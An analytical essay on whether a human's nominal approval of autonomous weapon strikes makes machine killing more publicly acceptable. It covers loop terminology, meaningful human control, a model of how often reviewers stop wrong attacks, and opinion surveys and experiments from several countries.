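# Whether nominal human oversight makes machine killing publicly acceptable

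## Weapons that select targets and the humans who supervise them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some are decades old. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that detects and destroys enemy radars, arguably met the definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Even a landmine fits the most common definition, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Software that can recognise vehicles and people in a video feed is newer, and so is its use in war.

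Many people hold that a human must make the final decision before a machine kills. Armies and weapon makers commonly reply that a human will, but this gives the public little information about what that person can do. The final decision could be made by an officer with ten minutes of video and a lawyer to consult, or by one with four seconds to decide whether to press a button. Whether the public distinguishes between these cases is an open question, as is whether the second officer's involvement changes who gets killed.

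### One strike, from detection to impact

In a hypothetical case, an army sends up a drone carrying a camera and a warhead to look for a rocket launcher on the back of a truck. American doctrine divides a strike like this into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the "kill chain", a nickname that also appears in The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*.

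The camera picks up a shape under some trees that might be a truck-mounted launcher (find). Closer images show what it probably is and where it stands (fix). The truck drives off and the drone follows (track). The next step carries most of the moral weight: choosing whether to attack this truck, with which weapon, and with what danger to anyone nearby (target). The drone dives (engage). Afterwards, another camera pass shows what the warhead destroyed and whom it killed (assess).

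Software can carry out any of these steps, but it matters a good deal which ones it does. Lundgren and Wood consider it much less troubling for a machine to follow a truck that a human has already identified than for a machine to find the truck and have a human follow it. The human has work to do in both cases, but in the second she plays no part in selecting the truck.

In one arrangement, a person operates the weapon directly, steering the drone, choosing a target such as a truck, and flying the drone into it. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked largely this way, with a human pilot who gave up control only for the final dive.

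She can also be *in the loop*, where the software finds the truck and proposes it as a target, but the drone can attack only after she authorizes it. If she is *on the loop*, the drone attacks by itself while she watches, and she can stop it. If she does nothing, the truck is spared when she is in the loop but attacked when she is on it, so a distracted or overloaded supervisor on the loop has the same effect as a consenting one. If nobody authorizes or supervises the attack, the human is *out of the loop*.

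A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or attack options for a human to accept or reject. It need not be part of a weapon. In the truck case, it might run on a computer at headquarters, search the drone's footage, and put the truck on a list of probable launchers. An officer would then accept the entry, and a pilot in an ordinary jet would drop the bomb. Wolf notes in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* that such systems have a human in the loop by definition. A person therefore makes the final decision, but may not be able to make it well.

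Sources use these terms differently. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so it covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons, which may attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, roughly match Just Security's description of a human in the loop. But *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, uses "semi-autonomous" for a human *on* the loop, so a reader who sees the word in a news story cannot be sure whether anyone approves each attack.

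Real weapons also move between the positions. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", meaning the drone can run the whole mission while a person watches. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its engineering. In September 2026, the United Nations expert group on these weapons instead adopted by consensus a description of lethal autonomous weapons as systems "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) observes that this focus on capability significantly widens the description's scope. Read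 literally, the description would cover the Altius even when an operator approves every attack.

With the most autonomous weapons, the human's role in practice can differ from the role on paper. The US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which both shoot down incoming fire, may allow for human control, but *Warfare* classes them as out of the loop in practical terms because a person monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine. The supervisor has a way to intervene but lacks the time to use it.

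The word "loop" hides this. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of how people talk about human oversight, traces the word to control engineering, where a sensor reading leads to an action and the action changes the next reading. A human in such a loop sees what her last correction did and can correct again. The paper argues that systems which produce decisions lack this feedback. In the truck case, once the officer has said yes and the truck has burned, no feedback can let her undo her decision. It concludes that placing a human in, on or next to the loop tells us little about who controls what.

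### Two effects that are easy to run together

Call oversight *nominal* when a human formally approves or supervises an attack but lacks the information, time, skill or authority to change the result. Call it *real* when the human can detect and stop wrong attacks more often than right ones. (A supervisor who blocked attacks at random would stop some wrong ones too, but nobody would want to call that control.) Adding a human to a machine can then change public judgment in two ways:

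- presence effect = judgment with a nominal overseer − judgment with no overseer
- quality effect = judgment with a real overseer − judgment with a nominal overseer

"Judgment" here may be acceptance of the weapon or blame for what it does.

A made-up example shows why the split matters. Suppose people rate the acceptability of the truck strike from 1 to 7, and the average is 3.0 with no human and 4.2 with a careful, well-informed officer who can refuse. If a rushed officer who knows nothing raises the rating to 4.0, most of the 1.2-point gain comes from her mere presence, but if she raises it only to 3.2, most of the gain comes from the careful officer's competence. A study that compares only "no human" with "careful human" would find the same 1.2-point gain in both cases, so it couldn't show whether presence or competence mattered more.

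If a human supervisor's presence alone makes the public more accepting of these weapons, a government can calm the public by adding a person who changes nothing. But if acceptance depends on the quality of the supervision, the government also has to give the supervisor enough time and information, or risk a backlash once people learn how targets are approved.

Governments cite the human's presence to reassure people about military AI. US military leaders have repeatedly told troops and the public that AI will not replace humans as the final decision-makers on strikes, including while using AI in the 2026 war against Iran, Task & Purpose reports in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the outlet that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting" the kill chain and AI "controlling" it. This distinction only asserts that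 humans are present unless someone also specifies what they can check. The United States has no rule requiring a human in the loop, Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though officials often invoke one. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. Companies have also entered the argument, most visibly when the AI developer Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over, among other things, the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons.

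### How researchers measure what people think

Opinion polls are the simplest way to measure public acceptance. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Of the three lethal uses, support was highest for AI that identifies potential targets for future air strikes, lower for AI that suggests attack options during combat, and lowest for a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The defense system was rated lowest of all six uses in every country.

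Even so, most of these publics did not reject it. The average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, and only with 4 does the remark about the United Kingdom make sense.)

The survey does not establish that support drops because people value a human's approval. Jungherr and colleagues label the middle item "human-in-the-loop", but its wording mentions no human. It describes only AI that uses live data to "make suggestions for attack options" during a battle, so respondents have to infer that somebody accepts or rejects the suggestions. The fully autonomous item also describes a defensive system, and one that does the destroying itself. Any of these differences could affect the ratings. The poll is good evidence that people like autonomous killing less than other military uses of AI, but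 weak evidence about what a supervising human adds and no evidence about whether the quality of supervision matters.

A second limit of polls is that a survey taken at one moment can't show why two attitudes occur together. In the same survey, people who saw AI as good for society were more favorable to its military use, by 0.45 points for each extra point on the benefits scale. The first attitude may produce the second, or both may come from something else, such as a general liking for technology.

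A vignette experiment avoids both problems. Researchers write versions of a short story, such as the strike on the truck, that differ in only one detail. The drone might attack by itself in one version and only after an officer presses "approve" in another. A computer assigns each participant a version at random, so each group has roughly the same proportions of hawks, doves, enthusiasts and skeptics. A difference in average ratings that is too large to be luck must therefore come from the changed detail. Random assignment is not random sampling, however, so an experiment on students can show convincingly that the officer's approval changed those students' ratings and still be a poor guide to what a country thinks.

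Vignettes carry a particular risk because readers fill in what the story leaves out. Many participants who read only that "an officer approved the strike" will picture an officer who looked carefully. Their ratings then mix the effect of her presence with the effect of the control they imagined she had. To isolate the effect of presence, researchers have to make clear in the story that the officer could not have changed anything. Careful researchers will also ask participants afterwards how much control they thought she had.

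Results from different experiments come on different scales, so researchers often convert them into an effect size. The most common is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose 100 people read that the drone attacked alone and give it an average acceptability of 3.4, while another 100 read that an officer approved and give it 4.0. If the standard deviation in both groups is 1.5, the effect size is *d* = 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this effect is small to medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "officer" group would rate the attack as more acceptable than a random person from the "alone" group about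 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

Studies can find the same effect size with different degrees of certainty. With 100 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval around that 0.4 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, which is from almost no effect to a nearly large one. With 1,000 in each group, it narrows to about 0.3 to 0.5.

### Four judgments about the same death

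The strike could go wrong and kill a driver whose "launcher" was a load of irrigation pipes. A researcher could ask about this in at least four ways, and the answers may differ.

*Acceptance* concerns whether it was right for the army to use this system in this way. People can judge that before anything has gone wrong, and Jungherr and colleagues measured only this. *Causal responsibility* concerns who or what caused the death. *Moral blame* concerns who deserves condemnation for it. *Legal liability* concerns whom the law can punish or make pay.

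The officer who pressed "approve" played a large causal role in the death, because the drone would not have fired without her click. She may deserve little blame if her screen showed what looked like a launcher and she had four seconds to decide. A general who bought the system knowing that it confused pipes with rockets played a much less direct role, but many people would blame him more.

Public opinion does not settle legal liability. An experiment can show whether people want the officer punished, but whether a court could punish her is a question for lawyers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, stresses that those laws bind the humans who plan, decide on or carry out attacks, rather than the machine itself.

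Claims that blame "moves" to the human need care. Suppose participants rate the general's and the officer's blame separately from 1 to 7, and the general gets a 6 when the drone attacks alone. If he drops to 4 when the story includes an officer, and she gets a 5, some of the blame has moved to her. If he stays at 6, she is blamed in addition to him, and none of his blame has moved. Some researchers instead have participants divide 100 points of blame among everyone involved. That design cannot distinguish the two cases, because any points given to the officer leave fewer for everyone else.

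## What separates nominal human oversight from real oversight

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) show in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a human can fire every shot and still control almost nothing. In their example, a person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. American diplomats made much the same point at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, in a statement quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). They said that an operator who approves recommended strikes by "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

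Horowitz and Scharre think a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see is clearly in control, even though all her information comes from sensors and computers, she may have only seconds to decide, and a computer steers the missile after launch. Their reason is that she combines the sensor data with what she knows about the weapon and the situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful. Distance, speed and reliance on machines therefore don't make oversight nominal by themselves. The problem for the person watching the bulb is that she learns nothing from it about the target.

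### Five conditions

In the truck case, the officer's oversight is real if she meets five conditions. She understands the case, having seen enough to tell a launcher from a load of pipes. She has time to look before the drone dives. She has the authority to refuse. She has an alternative to approving, such as holding fire or sending the drone round again. And she would stop a wrong attack, because she is awake, paying attention and cares who is in the truck. If she falls badly short on any of these, the attack goes ahead much as it would have without her.

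Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw a similar list from the philosophy of responsibility. They argue that anyone overseeing a risky AI system needs causal power (an available action that makes a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the job. They treat time pressure as a threat to these conditions, because an overseer may not be able to understand a warning in a few seconds, or to reach an override button that is available for only a split second.

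A NATO research team also requires that the human be able to predict how the system will behave. Boardman and McNeish list this ability among the team's six dimensions of human control in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The officer should know, for example, whether the drone will go after a similar truck if it loses sight of the first.

Formal authority to override a machine may also mean little in practice. One design principle in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that overriding a machine should not hurt a person's career, which matters wherever superiors judge officers by how many targets they process.

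Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. If they are right, an officer who approved the strike deserves the blame if she saw the pipes but not if she couldn't have known about them, even though her review protected the driver no better in the first case. Boardman and McNeish report that diplomats at the UN talks now use "nominal human control" to describe cases where a military includes a human mainly to satisfy policy or to serve as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a human who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control.

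### Meaningful human control

Nominal oversight fails to meet the standard usually called *meaningful human control*, which requires human control over a weapon to have substance and not only form. Horowitz and Scharre trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British policy by the campaign group Article 36. The report required adequate information about the target and the weapon's effects, a positive action by a human to start the attack, and accountability for the result. Article 36 (2016) later proposed a list that also included predictable, reliable technology and the potential to intervene in time.

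People disagree about how much information and control the standard requires. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another group critical of these weapons, wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that no army has met this requirement since the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back. They ask only for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. Their version seems better for comparing new weapons with old ones, because a test that almost every weapon in history fails cannot show what autonomy changes.

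A deeper disagreement is about what the standard is for. Some see it as a way to help armies obey the existing laws of war. Others want a new rule that would ban any weapon not meaningfully controlled by a human, even if the weapon complied with every existing law.

Neither view has become treaty law. The UN expert group's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Human Rights Watch (2025) treats as related to the meaningful human control it campaigns for. In November 2026, American and Russian opposition kept a UN review conference from agreeing on a treaty mandate, according to *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus,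 an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control. It starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that a person controls an action if the process behind it is her own and would respond to strong reasons to act otherwise. An agoraphobic who stays indoors while someone outside needs help fails this test because his phobia overrides a reason he accepts. The paper extends the theory to processes that run partly through machines and derives two necessary conditions for such control.

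The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, including how it would respond if the circumstances were different. Suppose the army wants to destroy launchers because they threaten a town. To meet the condition, the system would have to hold fire if a truck were carrying pipes instead, and stop if the commander learned of a ceasefire. A system can pass every ordinary test and still fail this one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies well, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

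The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a drone's weaknesses but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but think the drone is better than it is. Nobody meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith. The result is a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine does harm and nobody can justly be held responsible. The condition is also meant to prevent harm, since someone who understands both the weapon and her own responsibility has reason to act before anything goes wrong.

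Meaningful human control in this sense differs from real oversight by a reviewer. The reasons that the system tracks can be those of designers, lawmakers or commanders rather than the operator's. A weapon could therefore meet both conditions even if the officer who approves each attack has no more influence than the person watching the bulb. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good behavior. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful control, which is part of why she is guilty.

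The two conditions are also hard to check. *Meaningful human control* (2021) describes them as high-level requirements, with no general description yet of the system properties that would satisfy them. There is a simpler test for a single reviewer.

### Counting the attacks a reviewer stops

Suppose a machine proposes *N* attacks, and a share *e* of them are wrong, meaning that a well-informed officer who respected the laws of war would refuse them. A reviewer stops a wrong attack with probability *d* and a right one with probability *f*. On average:

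- wrong attacks carried out = *N* · *e* · (1 − *d*)
- right attacks stopped = *N* · (1 − *e*) · *f*

The reviewer can tell wrong attacks from right ones only if *d* is greater than *f*. The table uses invented numbers and assumes 1,000 proposed attacks, 10 percent of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong attacks stopped (of 100) | Right attacks stopped (of 900) | Wrong attacks carried out | Wrong share of attacks carried out |
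|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Refuses 10% at random | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| Hasty (*d* = 5%, *f* = 1%) | 5 | 9 | 95 | 9.6% |
| Careful (*d* = 60%, *f* = 5%) | 60 | 45 | 40 | 4.5% |

The random reviewer stops twice as many wrong attacks as the hasty one, but only by refusing attacks indiscriminately, so the attacks that go ahead are no better chosen than before. The hasty reviewer does discriminate, since 5 percent is more than 1 percent, but 95 of the 100 wrong attacks still go ahead, which hardly counts as real oversight. Real oversight therefore requires *d* to be greater than *f* and also high enough to matter. There is no formula for how high. Sterz and colleagues likewise treat effective oversight as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough.

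*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, like a radar operator's search for aircraft among specks of noise. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily she raises the alarm. Suppose a superior orders the hasty reviewer to be more suspicious but gives her no more time or information. On the theory's standard assumptions, she could stop 60 of the 100 wrong attacks only by also refusing about 300 of the 900 right ones. The careful reviewer stops the same 60 while refusing only 45 right ones. An army that wants this result has to improve what its reviewers can see and understand, not just tell them to be careful.

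Approval rates are a poor guide to whether oversight is real. The careful reviewer approves 89.5 percent of the proposals, but so would someone who refused 10.5 percent at random, and that person would stop only 10 or 11 of the wrong ones. Estimating *d* requires knowing which attacks were wrong.

Good oversight can also look bad to a commander. If only 1 percent of the proposals are wrong, the careful reviewer stops 6 wrong attacks and about 50 right ones, so roughly nine in ten of her refusals are mistakes. A commander who sees this may press her to refuse less often, and she will then stop fewer wrong attacks too.

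The formula counts a strike on one driver and a strike on a full apartment block as one wrong attack each, so it doesn't measure how severe the harm is. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by both the severity and the likelihood of harm. A fuller measure would weight each attack by the people it endangers. It would also count the harm from refusing a right attack, such as when a launcher that was spared fires on the town.

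### What an experiment has to compare

We can use these two probabilities to specify what an experiment on public attitudes should vary. One group reads about a machine with no human overseeing it, another about an officer whose *d* is barely above zero, and a third about an officer whose *d* is high and well above her *f*. Comparing the first two groups' responses gives the presence effect, and comparing the last two gives the quality effect.

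Nominal oversight satisfies people if having a human approve the machine's decisions clearly raises acceptance, but the quality of that oversight makes almost no difference. If quality clearly matters and the mere presence of a human makes almost no difference, people care about the control itself. Nominal oversight might even lower acceptance, if people find sham oversight worse than a machine that openly operates without any.

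A finding of "no significant quality effect" would not show that people are satisfied with hollow approval. For example, with 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a measured effect of 0.1 points could not rule out a true effect of 0.5 points, which would matter a good deal.

The stories also need the same outcome. Competent reviewers prevent deaths, so if the third story mentions fewer dead civilians, participants may be approving of the lower toll rather than the control. Researchers can avoid this by describing the same strike in all three stories, or by asking for judgments before anyone knows how the strike turned out. They also need to measure blame separately, because competence could raise both acceptance of the weapon and blame of the officer. *In the loop, out of sync* describes an experiment that varied both the human's place in the loop and the track and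 trace conditions, though its subject was a hospital triage system.

### Hard cases

Suppose the machine is always right and the officer approves everything. No wrong attacks go ahead, whatever her *d*, and her record is the same whether or not she studies each case. Whether her oversight is real depends on what she *would* do with a wrong proposal, and an army could test this by slipping some into her queue with the weapon disconnected. If she catches most of them, her oversight is real, even though the machine normally gives her nothing to correct. If she approves them, it is nominal, and the good results come from the machine alone. Nominal oversight becomes more likely as the machine improves. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is then rational to attend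 to something else.

An officer who can veto an attack but sees only the machine's summary is harder to classify. The fighter pilot also depends on machines for her information, so this alone can't disqualify the officer. It depends on whether the summary would look different if the attack were wrong. If the drone mistakes pipes for a launcher and the officer's screen shows only the words "rocket launcher", she sees the same thing she would see if the launcher were real. Her *d* then equals her *f*, however long she looks. A picture of the truck might let her see the mistake. A confidence score could also help if the machine really is less confident when it is wrong, but an officer who simply refuses everything below 80 percent is applying a rule that software could apply. Reviewers may lack time as well as evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who approved a targeting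 system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds without examining how it had classified people.

A commander may instead set strict limits and then leave the machine alone. She might allow it to attack only launchers, inside a small area with no houses, for two hours. Nobody reviews the individual attacks, so the human is out of the loop and there is no review to call nominal or real. Yet she may change the outcome more than a reviewer would, because her limits reduce *N* and *e* before any attack begins. If they cut the proposals to 600 and the wrong share to 2 percent (invented numbers again), 12 wrong attacks go ahead, compared with 40 under the careful reviewer. The GGE on LAWS draft lists such limits among the ways to secure human control, and Boardman and McNeish note that prior control may be the only feasible kind when an enemy jams communications or a missile arrives too fast.

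Whether this amounts to meaningful human control depends on what the commander understands. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree in principle, because they think humans can keep control at a distance in time and space, but they doubt that commanders today understand the weapons well enough to do so. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether civilians might enter the area, whether the enemy could tamper with the software, and whether her staff could switch the weapon off at once.

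The last case is a choice between one option and refusal. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Don't blame me*, in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, the screen showed six possible actions, and a decision-support system let participants select from six, four, two or one of them. Participants could also reject them all. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people with one selectable action felt less responsible than the others, but among those with two or more, the number of actions made no detectable difference. Those with one action rejected it in 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suspect that refusal was only a pseudo-choice, because it could not save the drone.

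Refusing a strike is different, because if the officer refuses to attack the truck, the driver lives. One option plus refusal can therefore be enough for real oversight, provided that the refusal holds and her superior doesn't pass the target to the next officer. Refusing is a much worse option on a warship with a missile apparently on its way, because it may mean losing the ship. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and this refusal is real but unattractive. Someone else may still bear most of the responsibility for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall a case in which a captain makes a man called Jim choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds the captain responsible because he set up the choice. By the same reasoning, an officer on the warship could have real oversight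 and still deserve less blame than the people who left her with only those two options.

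## Whether a human's approval makes machine killing more acceptable

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans say they want a human to decide. On 25 February 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult questioned 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. From 6 to 8 March the firm questioned another 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75 percent agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment", and 73 percent supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered military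 system can take a life. Support was also 73 percent when a second version of the approval question appeared later in the survey.

The 75 percent endorsed meaningful human judgment, while the 73 percent endorsed human approval, which may be only a formality because an operator can approve a strike without judging anything. The near-equal figures can't show whether Americans see a difference, because nobody had to choose between approval without judgment and real control. The first question contrasted meaningful judgment with leaving decisions "entirely" to AI, and the second contrasted approval with no approval. Someone content with any human, however rushed, has reason to say yes to both, and so does someone who wants a careful officer and assumes that anyone who must approve a strike will be careful.

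Another ARI question shows how much the wording matters. When Morning Consult asked whether AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide on their own to take a life in war, 57 percent said no and 29 percent said yes. The share ruling out every exception was 16 points lower than the share wanting an approval rule. At least 4 percent of the sample must have wanted meaningful human judgment in lethal decisions and also been willing to let an AI weapon decide alone. These people may just agree with most statements a pollster reads out, but the two views can also be consistent. A commander who confines a drone to a small area without houses has used her judgment, even though the drone then picks its targets by itself.

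The ITIF poll also suggests that some of the demand for human oversight comes from a wider unease about AI. Fifty-four percent were "very concerned" about AI-controlled weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement. But Morning Consult also asked about five other worries, including misinformation and the tracking of people's online activity, and between 53 and 56 percent were very concerned about each. The weapons would be expected to stand out if people had been thinking hard about who decides to kill. Many had probably not thought about it much, since more than half had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which prompted the poll.

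It is safe to say that most Americans dislike the idea of a machine killing without a human decision, but that is a separate question from how much a human's approval would change their view of a particular weapon.

### The drop in nine countries

The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues comes closer to answering this question, because people rated particular military uses of AI as well as general principles. The first three columns of figures below show the average rating, from 1 to 7, of how appropriate people found each of the three lethal uses. The last column shows average agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

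| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI suggests attack options in combat | AI defense system destroys units "without human intervention" | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
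| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

People rated AI that finds targets and AI that suggests attacks similarly. The gap was 0.02 points in the United States and 0.01 in China, and it exceeded 0.3 only in Finland. Ratings fell more everywhere between AI that suggests attacks and AI that destroys units, with drops ranging from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. The drop in the United States was 0.52 points, or about 0.28 standard deviations, which is a small effect by the usual rule of thumb.

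Jungherr and colleagues interpret this fall as a reaction to the removal of human oversight. They may be right, but the two systems also differ in other ways. One is defensive and destroys units itself, whereas the other only suggests ways to attack. The defense system is also the only one of the six uses in the survey whose description mentions humans, and it says that none intervene. That wording would prompt respondents to think about human control even if they had not been doing so before.

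People probably approve of defense more than attack, so the defensive wording may hide some of their aversion to machines that kill alone. Jungherr and colleagues similarly expect principled objections to matter more for an offensive system. The word "destroys" probably makes the aversion to such machines look larger. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so the 0.52 points could overstate or understate how much human oversight matters to Americans. A cleaner comparison would describe the same defense system twice, once firing by itself and once firing only after an officer approves.

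The last column is harder to explain because Americans gave an average of 6.05 to the rule that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, yet gave 4.31, slightly above the middle of the scale, to a system that seems to break it. About a fifth of them said they could not assess the system, so the two averages come from slightly different groups. Across all nine countries, people with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy rated the defense system lower, but how beneficial they thought AI was for society predicted that rating about four times as strongly.

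Some respondents may have assumed that a human had switched the system on and set its limits, and counted that as human control. Others may sincerely hold the principle but make an exception for defense. Either way, agreement with a rule about human control doesn't reliably predict whether people will reject a weapon that lacks such control, so the 79 percent in the ITIF poll probably overstates how many would object to a specific autonomous system.

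### An old argument about what surveys can show

The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the public conscience where no treaty settles a question. Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that public hostility brings the weapons under this clause, so opinion research may have a legal use. Horowitz tested this argument in an experiment published in 2016 and found that public support for the weapons rose when people read that other countries were developing them or that they would protect soldiers. He concluded that it was too early to claim that the weapons violate the public conscience.

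Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who had run an earlier poll on the subject, argued in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had asked leading questions, which can produce almost any answer a researcher wants. Horowitz replied on the same international relations blog, in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), that researchers routinely vary the framing of a question in this way, including on torture and drones.

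Carpenter's objection is strong against anyone who infers a country's moral views from the answers of people who have just heard one side's best argument. It is much weaker against an experiment that measures only what changes when a story includes a human. But much of the later research has varied or compared other things. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, used American surveys from 2018 and 2020 to compare attitudes to autonomous weapons with attitudes to autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defense. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, returned to the effect of outside threats with a sample of 2,500 Americans. Fewer researchers have varied how much control the human has.

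### Experiments that vary human control

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied the level of automation from full human control to full machine autonomy, and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for a drone operator after a mistake killed civilians. Their abstract gives results for trust and blame but not for support.

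Zwald and colleagues found that a system's level of autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought it was. Interpersonal trust, the kind that people place in one another rather than in a tool, fell as the machine did more by itself. If people wanted a human mainly to catch the machine's mistakes, they should have thought the system more reliable when a human had more control over it. In this experiment, then, people seem to have missed something other than accuracy when the human's role shrank.

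People also blamed the operator less as autonomy rose. They seem to have adjusted their judgment to how much control the story gave her, at least when the story made that clear. This does not show how they would judge an operator who approves every strike but controls none of them, because her formal role implies control that she does not have.

A Japanese study, *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems* (Arai and Matsumoto, 2023), measured willingness to use the weapons, which is closer to acceptance. It asked people to imagine making decisions for a country at war and fighting in an enemy city. Sending soldiers would cause 10 casualties among their own troops, 100 among enemy troops and 100 among enemy civilians. Autonomous weapons would cause no casualties on their own side and 100 in total on the other. A similar scenario replaced these with remote weapons, so a human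 would still make the judgments. Of the 445 people whose answers passed a quality check, 48.8 percent would use the autonomous weapons and 57.1 percent the remote ones.

Arai and Matsumoto expected people to prefer remote weapons to autonomous ones. They describe the difference as not significant and reject their hypothesis, but they report no test of it, and their conclusion is doubtful given their own figures. All 445 participants answered about both weapons, and 37 more would use the remote kind than the autonomous kind. By the usual 5 percent standard, that difference would not be significant only if at least 357 participants were willing to use one weapon but not the other. It seems unlikely that four in five people answered two such similar questions differently. The study is better read as evidence of a modest preference for a human operator.

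When Arai and Matsumoto replaced the imaginary country in the story with Japan, the respondents' own country, 58.4 percent would use the autonomous weapons, almost ten points more than before. Having a human operator made people more willing to use a weapon for the imaginary country by about the same amount.

In the same study, 37 percent of participants said that autonomous weapons would increase enemy civilian casualties, although the scenario ruled this out. It gave 100 enemy civilian casualties without the weapons and only 100 enemy casualties of any kind with them. These participants may have misread the numbers or not believed them, so people who design such scenarios cannot assume that participants will answer according to the stated numbers. Of those who thought the weapons would harm more civilians, 41 percent would use them, compared with 78 percent of those who thought the weapons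 would harm fewer.

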